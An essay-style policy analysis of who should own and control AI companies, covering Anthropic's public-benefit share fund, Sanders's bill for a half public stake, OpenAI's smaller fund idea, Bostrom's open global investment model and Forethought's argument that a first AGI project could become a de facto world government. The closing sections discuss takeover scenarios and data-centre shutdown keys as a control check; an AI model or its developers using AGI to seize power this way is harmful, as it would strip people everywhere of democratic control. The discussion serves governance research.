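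The fund holds 846.8 million shares, worth about $82 billion at the closing price on 19 November, or roughly $240 for each American or $10 for each person in the world. How fast the stake could grow depends on the baseline and detailed milestones, which Anthropic had not disclosed when it announced the fund, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge Contrasts With Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Price*. If the company's value rose tenfold from the baseline and the board approved every addition, the fund's stake would depend on how each 50 per cent rise is measured. Measuring from the last milestone would give five additions and a 15 per cent stake, while measuring from the original baseline would give eighteen additions and a 41 per cent stake.

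Anthropic decides where the money goes because it wholly owns the fund, which is a company. The shares stay inside the group until the fund gives something away. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, such a company can pay individuals more freely than a charity can, but it has to disclose less and, unlike a foundation, need not distribute at least 5 per cent of its assets each year. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted in the report, sees the announcement as "more of an intention to do things in the future". This structure may still be reasonable, since nobody knows yet what kind of help people will need. But it gives future recipients no legal claim to the money, so the arrangement is close to what Trammell and Ho call pure philanthropy.

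The fund also gives the public no say over Claude, because its Class N shares have no votes. The founders' control of the company doesn't depend on how many shares they keep. Each has promised to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares, and Lichtenberg notes that they could each give away 98 per cent and still have a say over the controlling vote. Together, the fund, the founders' promises and employees' pledges would dedicate about a fifth of the company's shares to public benefit. They could transfer an enormous amount of income without giving the recipients any control.

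Musk has promised something smaller that could be harder to take back. He wrote in October that in 2027 he would give one of his SpaceX shares to "every kid in America", the first of many. Reuters estimated the cost at $11 billion for 72 million children, or about $150 each. Musk held about 6.42 billion SpaceX shares in June, so the gift would be just over 1 per cent of his holding. He alone chose the recipients, and he could change his mind, because a promise of a gift is rarely enforceable. Once he transferred the shares, however, the children would own them and he couldn't reclaim them. In that respect the children would have stronger rights than anyone Anthropic's fund might help, though one share among billions would give each child no real influence over xAI.

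OpenAI's foundation has committed $1 billion to grants, and the company has proposed a national fund that would own assets across the economy on the public's behalf. Investors already profit on a much larger scale without controlling the companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and in November it had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic alone. MGX can sell its shares whenever the rules of the listing allow, while the fund's beneficiaries could not sell their interest in the fund.

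### What the state can impose without owning shares

Unlike a gift, a tax gives the public a share of a company's income without anyone's consent. But taxes on profits raise little from a company that spends most of its revenue on growth. Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and operating income of $1.0 billion. The federal corporate tax rate is 21 per cent, so even with no deductions the government would have collected about $0.2 billion.

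A wealth tax could reduce a founder's control of a company, because the founder might have to sell voting shares to pay it. Meta's plan would weaken that effect, because about half of Zuckerberg's holding would be non-voting shares and he could freely sell a fifth of those. He could therefore pay a tax of about a tenth of his holding without losing any votes.

Legal liability can also change products when shareholder votes can't. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise concerns about children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, The Straits Times reports. The government can also restrict customers' access to a product, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5. But a restriction on sales doesn't necessarily stop a company from using a model internally, and a company with AGI might earn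 more by using it to run factories than by selling access to it.

Export controls give the government power over machines it doesn't own. The Commerce Department requires licences to export advanced AI chips to China, so it has some influence over where companies can build data centres. Like Harrow's regulator, it can use licences to block a project but not to order one.

The government is also a large customer, and in 2026 the Defense Department tried to use that position to change Anthropic's rules. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to Askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. This was a heavier penalty than cancelling a contract, because a supply-chain designation can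 also keep a company's products out of other contractors' military work.

A federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, and the case there ended, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The department can still buy its AI elsewhere, and other trial judges need not follow the ruling. Even so, the ruling suggests that courts can stop a government from using its power as a customer to punish a company that rejects its terms. The court protected a company that had refused to help with mass surveillance, but the same protection could cover a company that refused a request most voters supported.

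Emergency powers come closest to letting the state give AI companies orders. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work. During the dispute, Amodei said the department had threatened to use the act to make Anthropic remove its limits on Claude. It is unclear whether the act allows this. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised him to seize them. Congress could give a president such power over AI companies by law, so this limit protects their owners more from a president acting alone than from the state as a whole.

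The newest arrangement is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology chiefs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves, using internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. An auditor could find a problem that managers had missed or hidden, and publicity or a threat of legislation might then make the company act. Otherwise its directors would decide whether to act, and Meta's directors need Zuckerberg's votes to keep their seats.

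## Public stakes in AI companies

A government can tax and regulate an AI company without owning any of it, but a later government can repeal the tax, and regulations mostly forbid things. Shares would give the public a claim on profits for as long as the company lasts and, with enough votes, a say in who runs it. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each raised the idea of a public stake in American AI companies. A 5 per cent stake would pay each American between $6 and $100 a year and would not change who controls the companies. Sanders wants the public to own half of every large AI company, which would transfer a great deal of control, but citizens would exercise it only through a commission that the president appoints.

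### What different stakes give the state

A state can own shares in a company without running it, as most shareholders do. Suppose a government buys a quarter of the outside investors' shares in Harrow, the imaginary AI company whose founder has 60 per cent of the votes. In a year when Harrow pays out $20 billion, the government receives a tenth, $2 billion. It also gets a tenth of the votes, but the founder can outvote all the other shareholders combined, so non-voting shares would serve the government just as well.

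A tenth of the votes gives a shareholder more influence in a company with no controlling owner, where it may be the largest single block. The US government bought about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion under a 2025 agreement, without taking a board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, but not necessarily a share of the profits. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of the company's merger with Nippon Steel. At Harrow, a golden share might let the government block the closure of a power plant, but it couldn't make Harrow build a new one. The founder could also close every warehouse in the country if the veto didn't cover warehouses.

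A government with exactly half the shareholder votes could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one. In practice it would usually win, because some small shareholders never vote. Its main power would be to elect directors, who can dismiss the chief executive.

The state can also take income from companies without owning shares in them. Since January 2026, US licensing rules have required part of the proceeds from some AI chip sales to China to go to the government. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) puts this portion at 15 to 20 per cent. The government owns no part of Nvidia, the largest maker of such chips.

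### Half of every large AI company

Sanders set out his plan in June 2026 in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill for the U.S. Senate. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robots or large AI models. A model counts as large if training it took at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the Treasury would update each year. The tax would therefore apply to chipmakers and manufacturers of industrial robots as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. That breadth makes sense if the aim is to share the income of an AGI economy, since much of that income might go to the owners of robots and data centres.

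Each company would pay the tax in new shares until the Treasury held half. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue 100 more rather than hand over 50 existing ones. The owners would keep all their shares, but each share would carry half its former claim on the company.

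The Treasury would receive the same mix of share classes as the existing owners hold, which would end founders' control. The founder in the earlier dual-class example, who holds a tenth of the shares, would go from 52.6 per cent of the votes to 26.3 per cent, and the Treasury would have half. If Meta spun off its AI business with its present share classes, Mark Zuckerberg would have 30.3 per cent of the new company's votes instead of 60.6 per cent. At Anthropic, a trust holds a single share that lets it elect most of the board. Read literally, the bill would give the Treasury a second such share, so neither the trust nor the government could choose those directors alone.

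The bill would also make companies separate AI from their other business within 90 days, so that the public would receive, for example, half of Google's AI business but none of its advertising business. An AI company could not belong to a company that did anything else. Google DeepMind would have to leave Alphabet, and Microsoft would apparently have to give up its stake in OpenAI. Ninety days seems very short, because Google has built its own models into its search engine and office software. A company could not avoid the tax by moving its headquarters abroad if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States.

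An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the Treasury's votes. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from a list supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from a list supplied by the Speaker of the House. One member would represent labour, another would represent public safety or national security, and three would be experts in fund management, AI and privacy. No more than four could belong to the same party. The president could dismiss a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members could not own shares in the companies they oversaw, or work for one in the two years before joining the commission or the five years after leaving it.

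The commission would appoint as many representatives to each company's board as its shareholding allowed. They would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Nobody could successfully sue them for doing so at other shareholders' expense. In most companies, a director who knowingly sacrificed profits to protect jobs in other industries would risk a lawsuit.

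Directors can demand to see the instructions that a company's AI systems follow, so the commission's representatives would come much closer to operational control than the holder of a golden share does. Citizens would remain several steps away, because they would elect a president and Congress, who would choose the commissioners, who would choose directors to supervise the managers. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, but citizens who objected would have to wait for five-year terms to end or persuade Congress to change the law.

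### Where the $7 trillion would come from

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current prices and suggests paying out 5 per cent a year. That is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million Americans, which matches the office's figure of more than $1,000.

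The valuation is harder to check, because the announcement doesn't list the companies behind it. If a half stake in them is worth $7 trillion, together they are worth $14 trillion. Nvidia was worth about $5 trillion at the time, and investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, which leaves about $8 trillion for all the others. Much of that would have to come from the AI businesses of companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Those businesses have no market price because they haven't yet been separated from their parent companies. A longer list could produce a larger total. TechRadar (2026) reports that, by Goldman Sachs's count, the combined market value of AI companies has risen by over $27 trillion since late 2022. But the tax might lower the value of every company on the list if investors expected the new directors to put other goals ahead of profit.

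Even if the fund held $7 trillion in shares, it might not have $350 billion to spend. The bill would not require it to sell shares to make the payments, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. He acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. Private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive equal dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Anthropic's share would be 5 per cent of its market value, or about $82 billion a year at November prices, while its operating income in the second quarter of 2026 was $1.0 billion.

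The commission could press for larger dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on data centres and research, and their shares might be worth less later. The payments would be more realistic if AGI made the companies as profitable as their share prices imply. Otherwise, the share prices would probably fall, and 5 per cent of the fund would be a smaller sum.

Congress would also have to approve the spending. The bill authorises Congress to use 5 per cent of the fund each year and lets it choose between cash payments and services such as health care, education and housing. An American expecting $1,000 would therefore have a weaker claim to the money than a shareholder whose company had declared a dividend.

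### A twentieth instead of a half

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) suggests a milder approach, a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in the growth that AI brings. The company calls its ideas "early and exploratory" and has received more than 400 responses to them.

In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman was floating the idea of a 5 per cent contribution from each leading AI company, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). OpenAI's valuation has since risen, and in the autumn the company was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). The table applies Sanders's 5 per cent yearly payout to stakes of different sizes.

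| Public stake | Value of the fund | Yearly payout | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $43 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $3.5 billion | $10 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $35 billion | $102 |
| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |

OpenAI would have to be worth about $137 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year, for a 5 per cent stake in it alone to pay every American $1,000 a year. Supporters of AGI sometimes predict growth on that scale, but by then people might have lost their wages and need far more than $1,000.

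The smaller stake would bring almost no control either. OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors whatever other shareholders want, and Zuckerberg would still have most of the votes at Meta. Sanders told Roll Call and other reporters that he wanted to go further than Altman and give the public "the ability to stand up and say no". But companies might agree to the smaller stake. OpenAI could give away 5% of its shares without a new tax or a long court case, and a fund that already existed would be easier to enlarge.

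### The politics of a public stake

Sanders's bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026. Democrats won the midterm elections and will control Congress in 2027, but to enact it they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Sanders has since proposed a form of control that would not require the government to own any part of an AI company. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before release.

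Trump has suggested public stakes in AI companies without saying how large they should be or what the government would do with them. In June he spoke of giving "pieces" of the companies to the public, and he later told TIME that he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no talks about a stake. Fortune cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants to put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would use them to fund Trump Accounts. In late November Trump said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia too.

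The public seems to like Sanders's idea. In a June survey of 1,690 American adults by the research firm Verasight, 69 per cent supported forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to Financial Express' *Tech layoffs are surging*. Support fell only to 64 per cent when the question mentioned Sanders. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* cautions that wording can affect such results. Few respondents had probably thought much about how the commission would vote or what the tax might do to investment, and a campaign against the bill would raise both issues.

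### Alaska, Norway and Intel

Sanders points to Alaska as a precedent. The state's Permanent Fund, built from oil revenue, holds more than $89 billion and pays residents a dividend. The dividend was $3,284 per person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Five per cent of the fund would be about $6,000 for each of some 740,000 Alaskans, so in 2025 most of what the fund could provide did not reach them as cash. Legislators decide each year how much to pay in dividends and how much to spend on public services. Alaska shows that a public fund can pay dividends for decades, but that legislators can also cut them by more than two-thirds in three years.

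Norway's fund is the best evidence that a state can own shares on a vast scale without running companies. It invests only outside Norway and in thousands of companies, so it usually owns a small percentage of each. It votes at shareholder meetings but doesn't try to control the companies. The Norwegian government also spends less of its fund than Sanders proposes, with a guideline of about 3 per cent a year.

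Alaska's and Norway's funds both began with public money. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) describes sovereign wealth funds as investing surplus state revenue. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy reports an objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that Alaska and Norway were using revenue from resources they already owned or controlled. Sanders's fund would instead begin by taking shares from private owners. This difference affects whether the tax is fair and how investors would react, but Alaska's experience with dividends applies equally once a fund has the shares.

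Intel is a more recent test of whether the public can profit. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the government's stake was worth five times what it had paid. The gain was about $36 billion, or a little over $100 per American, but no American has a personal claim to any of it. Trump ordered work on a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but DeHaven notes that no formal fund exists and that an executive order can't create one. Intel's gain is also weak evidence about the government's other investments. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the government had acquired stakes in 41 companies by late November. Most of the roughly $10 billion it had committed by February was in Intel.

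### Expropriation and new investment

Many critics see taking half of a company's shares without payment as expropriation. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, but not for money it collects in tax. Sanders wrote his plan as an excise tax, which may help in court, but judges could decide that taking half the shares is a seizure that requires payment. The bill's stated justification is that AI gets its value from humanity's collective knowledge. Even if that gives the public a moral claim to the shares, investors might stop funding AI companies.

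Sanders's office calls the tax "one-time", but it would apply to every new company whose AI sales passed $200 million. A tax only on what investors had already built couldn't undo their investment, and if they believed it would never be repeated, they would have little reason to invest less. Under this tax, however, early investors in a start-up would expect to lose half their stake if it succeeded. A company close to the threshold might also hold down its sales, because its owners would gain from crossing only if doing so more than doubled the company's value.

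Later share sales would be taxed too, since the company would have to give the Treasury one free share for every new share it issued. Suppose the Treasury owns half of a $200 billion company, which sells $20 billion of new shares to build a data centre. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is worth $220 billion. The Treasury's half grows to $110 billion, although it contributed nothing. The new investors have the $20 billion of shares they paid for, and the older private owners' stake falls from $100 billion to $90 billion. The older owners break even only if the data centre is worth $40 billion, twice its cost.

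A company could avoid this by borrowing or spending its profits, in which case the Treasury and the private owners would share the cost equally. Young companies have small profits and may struggle to borrow, so the rule would hurt them most. OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in a single round in March. The rule also covers shares that companies give to employees as pay.

Congress could fix this part of the bill without giving up public ownership. It could let the Treasury's stake shrink when a company sells shares for cash, although this would slowly reduce the public's share of the votes. Alternatively, the fund could pay the same price as other investors for its matching shares, if it had the money. Congress could also phase in the stake as sales grow, starting with a small share at $200 million and reaching half only at a much higher figure.

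### The state as owner and regulator

*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), a Schneier on Security essay that supports Sanders's goals, objects that a government that owned half of Nvidia might be slow to pass a law that would halve the company's profits. If Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's stake would double in value, so its managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as private investors do. According to the essay, the government would loosen regulation, suppress competition and encourage the use of AI even where it does harm. DeHaven makes a similar point about neutrality, noting that the government also buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them.

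Voters would have the same conflict. If a safety rule cut the value of every AI company by 10 per cent, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and its yearly payout would fall by about $100 per person. Some voters would accept the loss for more safety, but opponents of the rule could advertise the exact amount it would cost each family.

Governments already have a financial interest in companies' profits. The federal corporate tax takes 21 per cent, yet Congress still passes laws that reduce profits. If the Treasury also owned half of what was left, the public's total share would rise to 60.5 per cent. This would greatly enlarge the existing conflict between collecting money from companies and regulating them. The commissioners in Sanders's bill would also have different duties from private fund managers, because the bill tells them to pursue public safety and asks only that companies stay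 solvent. It is hard to predict whether they would keep to this when a safety decision threatened next year's payments.

Norway invests abroad, so it largely avoids the conflict between owning and regulating companies. The United States couldn't do this and also own shares in its leading AI companies, though a smaller country could buy shares in them. The Windfall Trust, a research firm quoted by Financial Express, says a national fund may have to choose between the best returns, perhaps from a foreign AI company, and influence over AI at home. For the United States, the nearest equivalent to Norway's approach is Kalash's proposal for a fund separate from the regulators, with its voting rights capped or suspended. This would remove some ways of favouring a company, but ministers would still know that a fall in its share price would cost the public money.

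### Presidents and boardrooms

Independent commissioners could resist pressure from ministers, but a president would help choose them. Sanders's office describes the lists of candidates as bipartisan, but the leaders of the majority party in each chamber would write them. For five of the seven seats, they would have to consult a senior member of the other party but wouldn't have to take that person's advice. If one party held the White House and both chambers, it could choose all seven members, using sympathetic independents to stay within the limit of four from one party. The terms aren't staggered, so one president might appoint the whole commission and the next might appoint nobody. Members couldn't be dismissed without cause, which would give them some protection, though a president might challenge that rule in court as a limit on executive power.

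The American Action Forum expects politics to spread from the commission to the companies. Suppliers would care less about having the best product and more about their relationship with the White House, and other directors might change their votes for fear of retaliation. It also argues that common representatives could lead rival AI companies to cooperate instead of compete. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but representatives with identical goals might vote the same way without being told to. The think tank overstates the law when it calls common ownership generally illegal. The law it cites stops a person from serving as a director of two competing companies, but investment funds routinely own shares in competitors.

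Recent federal deals give some reason to worry about political pressure. Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, days before announcing that Tan had agreed to give the government its stake. The Commerce Department reportedly demanded 51 per cent of Pure Lithium, a battery start-up, according to the Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt*. The company offered 9.9 per cent, and the deal fell through. Either party could inherit this influence. The Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes Doug Farrar, a former Biden administration official, who sees the stakes in AI suppliers as "an important point of leverage" for a future president, especially a Democrat who wants to regulate the industry.

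Wilkins and Tucker, who defend public ownership in The Nation, reply that the main issue is whether the public has a meaningful say in how a few companies reshape work and public debate. They criticise Trump's deals because he made them with almost no public discussion. They also point out that public bodies own all or part of Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel. Those companies show that public stakes are compatible with democracy and competitive markets. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because a government that controlled most AI companies might gain power over nearly every industry, whereas influencing Volkswagen gives it some power over car factories.

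Barring the government from owning shares wouldn't stop presidents from influencing company boards either. In November Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, less than two weeks after removing him, and CBS News describes the White House's role as instrumental. The government owned no Nvidia shares, but Trump personally held tens of millions of dollars' worth. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest. A commission that published its votes would have given voters a record of what the government wanted and who voted for it.

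Today, a president who wants to influence a company has to persuade or threaten directors whom other people elected. Under Sanders's bill, a president with a loyal commission could control half the votes at every large AI company. Congress could make that harder by staggering the commissioners' terms, giving the minority party its own seats to fill, and requiring five of seven votes to replace a chief executive. Those rules would also make it harder for a newly elected majority to change how the companies are run.

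## Whether companies or governments should build AGI

Public stakes would leave companies in charge of building AGI, but a government could build it instead, alone or with other countries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most developed case for companies, and the research organisation Forethought makes the most developed one for governments. They differ most over whether a state should be able to take over an AGI company. Bostrom wants to make a takeover difficult so that investors everywhere can trust the company. Forethought thinks the threat of a takeover is the main reason a company would be unlikely to end up ruling the world.

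### A company open to the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies build AGI, that people and governments anywhere can buy shares in them, and that the host government regulates the companies but promises not to seize them. He calls this open global investment (OGI). It could involve one company or several, but his fullest example is a single listed American company, AGI Corp. Private investors, foreign governments and sovereign wealth funds could all invest, including those from countries that the United States regards as rivals, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country.

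All of AGI Corp's shares would earn profits, but their voting power would differ. Class A shares would have one vote each, Class B shares would have ten, and Class C shares would have 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares. The company might reserve the other classes for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI, and give founders Class C shares.

The US government could still block unsafe products, or halt development until AGI Corp met safety standards. It would give up the power to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign investors to sell their shares. Bostrom would put these promises into laws and treaties where possible, and add practical obstacles to breaking them. AGI Corp could hold some of its intellectual property through foreign companies and spread its data centres across several countries. The data centres could be designed to shut down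 unless enough countries kept sending them coded messages. If nine countries held keys and the machines needed six messages, any four countries could stop them by withholding theirs.

Bostrom gives three reasons for the model. Property law is older and better tested than any new institution designed for AGI. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries something to lose from a seizure, and would let rival states share in AGI without racing to build their own. Companies and governments might also accept the model, because it is close to the current system.

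It is closer now than when he wrote in June 2025, because Anthropic and xAI's owner, SpaceX, have since sold shares to the public, though those shares give buyers almost no control.

Some critics object that OGI would reward founders and early investors for building something that may endanger everyone. A defender can reply that these people followed the rules of their time and that governments could still raise taxes on enormous gains, if the rates stayed well short of confiscation. Others doubt that the United States could keep its promise. A later Congress can repeal the law, and a president who believed that AGI would decide the next war might ignore a treaty.

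Bostrom takes the second worry seriously and compares AGI companies with arms manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin, which the US government controls closely without owning. Those companies protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in politically important districts. An AGI company would employ few people for its size and might take the blame for mass unemployment, so politicians would have less reason to defend it. He hopes that politicians and rich investors who owned its shares would defend it anyway. That might work, but voters would then find it harder to tax or restrain the company, because the people with the most political influence would profit from leaving it alone.

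### Who would own a share of AGI

Bostrom disputes the common assumption that a government project would be more inclusive than a company. His argument uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything.

The Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B, where B is the area under a curve showing the share of the total that each fraction of the world's people owns, counting from the poorest. Americans are 4.2 per cent of humanity. If the United States nationalises AGI and every American has an equal stake, the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8 per cent of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle of ½ × 0.042 = 0.021, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

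Bostrom estimates inequality under OGI from the current distribution of share ownership worldwide. The Gini coefficient of global wealth is about 0.89, and shares are more concentrated than wealth as a whole, so he estimates 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure, OGI is slightly more equal than a national project, even on the generous assumption that every American would have an equal stake in the project. He expects taxes to increase this advantage, since other governments would tax their own residents' dividends and spend some of the money on people without shares.

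The comparison favours OGI more on profits than on control. Suppose 1 of every 100 AGI Corp shares is Class C, 9 are Class B and 90 are Class A. The Class C share has 1,000 of the 1,180 votes, or 85 per cent. If a few founders hold the Class C shares and everyone else's votes are as unequal as share ownership is now, the Gini coefficient for votes is about 0.99, which is more unequal than under the national project. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrations and that both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely. But the founders of today's AI companies have mostly kept control when they sold shares, so a version of OGI with concentrated votes seems more likely.

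The coefficient also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A German with a pension fund would do better under OGI, while an American with no savings would do better with an equal stake in a national project. A farmer in Malawi who owns no shares would get nothing directly from either. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to invest, and could let those people decide how the shares are voted. Someone would have to pay for the shares, though, and the price might be very high by the time everyone agreed that AGI was coming.

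He also points out that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which manage other people's investments, cast about a quarter of the shareholder votes in large American companies. He compares savers letting these companies vote for them to voters delegating power to politicians. Savers can move their money to another manager, as voters can switch parties, but savers' influence depends on how much money they have.

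### If the first AGI project governed the world

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, which would make share ownership much less important. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose instructions it follows, and by default the project's governing board would have the last word. If an intelligence explosion followed, in which AI systems improved AI until they far surpassed people, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. Nobody would have chosen the project as a world government, and it would decide for itself whether to hand power back.

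Forethought doesn't predict this. The argument assumes that the developers can make AGI do what they want. It also assumes that the intelligence explosion is large, fast and long-lasting, and happens mostly inside one project, without much help from chipmakers or other outsiders. If competitors caught up within months, or if building robots and power stations took years, other countries would have time to respond.

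Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to reach this position. The government of the company's home country starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take control of it once it becomes alarmingly powerful. A government-led project has no such authority above it, although other countries could threaten war or withhold the equipment needed to make chips.

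Forethought concludes that governments should lead, although the preceding argument seems to favor leaving AGI to companies. It expects a government to intervene in a successful private project anyway, which would result in a national project hastily set up by one country. If no government intervened, the chief executive might outwit or ignore the board and become a dictator. If that didn't happen, the largest shareholders would govern the world. Democracies have long practice at limiting rulers, whereas company law exists to settle disputes among investors and is untested on political power.

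Whether this outweighs a company's smaller chance of becoming a world government depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose a company had a 2 per cent chance of becoming a world government and, if it did, a 90 per cent chance of turning into a dictatorship. Suppose a coalition of governments had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a world government and, if it did, a 10 per cent chance of turning into a dictatorship. The risk of a world dictatorship would be 1.8 per cent with the company and 1 per cent with the coalition. But if the coalition's chance of turning into a dictatorship were 30 per cent, its risk would be 3 per cent and the company would be safer.

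A company is a poor candidate for world government mostly because its own state could seize it, but Bostrom's investor protections under OGI would make seizure slow and expensive. If Forethought is right about the intelligence explosion, these protections would weaken an important check on the company. If the explosion never comes, they would mainly protect investors from a greedy government.

Forethought proposes that several governments share control of the project, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could resist. It prefers a coalition of democracies to a project open to every country, partly because the United States would probably refuse to give up as much power as the latter would require. It also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases the number with a say 100 million times, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight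 billion increases it only about tenfold. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

Forethought would make the arrangement temporary, since people could design a better one later with AGI's help. It would also fix each country's share of the votes in advance, because if votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens.

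Forethought holds these conclusions weakly. It argues only that the possibility of a world government makes such a project more attractive. It published the work as unfinished research that it did not plan to continue.

### A national project

The usual model for a national AGI project is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. It shows that a government with money and a sense of emergency can develop a difficult technology quickly, and that it can do so with very little oversight from elected representatives. According to histories that Bostrom cites, only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and they learned very little about it. Vice President Harry Truman did not know about it until he became president. Congress now has committees that oversee secret programmes, but the government would have similar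 reasons to limit what their members knew about an AGI project.

Sam Altman has mused that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. A government could start its own laboratory, but most proposals would have it take over existing companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argue for doing so if investors lose interest. Investors haven't lost interest in Anthropic, which was worth about $1.6 trillion in November 2026.

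At that price and the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking, buying both companies would cost about $3 trillion. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would pay the owners nothing. He sees AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and proposes using the Defense Production Act to take it from them. That would stretch the act far beyond setting priorities for defence orders, and the Constitution would still require the government to pay the owners. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control whether or not owners are paid, and notes that people have called for it in every major technological revolution.

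Socialists disagree about nationalisation too. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict devastating job losses have little reason to complain if the public takes partial ownership of their companies. In the same magazine, *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that employers want AI to make labour cheaper, and that changing the owner would not change this. A public owner could give the AI different goals, but might not want to, since governments also like to cut their wage bills. Meyerson (2026) quotes the socialist Michael Harrington's remark that "any idiot can nationalize a company" and that the harder task is to socialise it, which would mean giving control to citizens as well as to the state.

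### A laboratory like CERN

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs jointly to its member governments. A similar laboratory for AI would represent more countries than a national project, and no single government could command it. Bostrom doubts that it could keep secrets, since its staff would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic protection. Espionage matters little in particle physics, but a stolen AGI could be extremely dangerous. He also doubts that the laboratory could keep up with companies.

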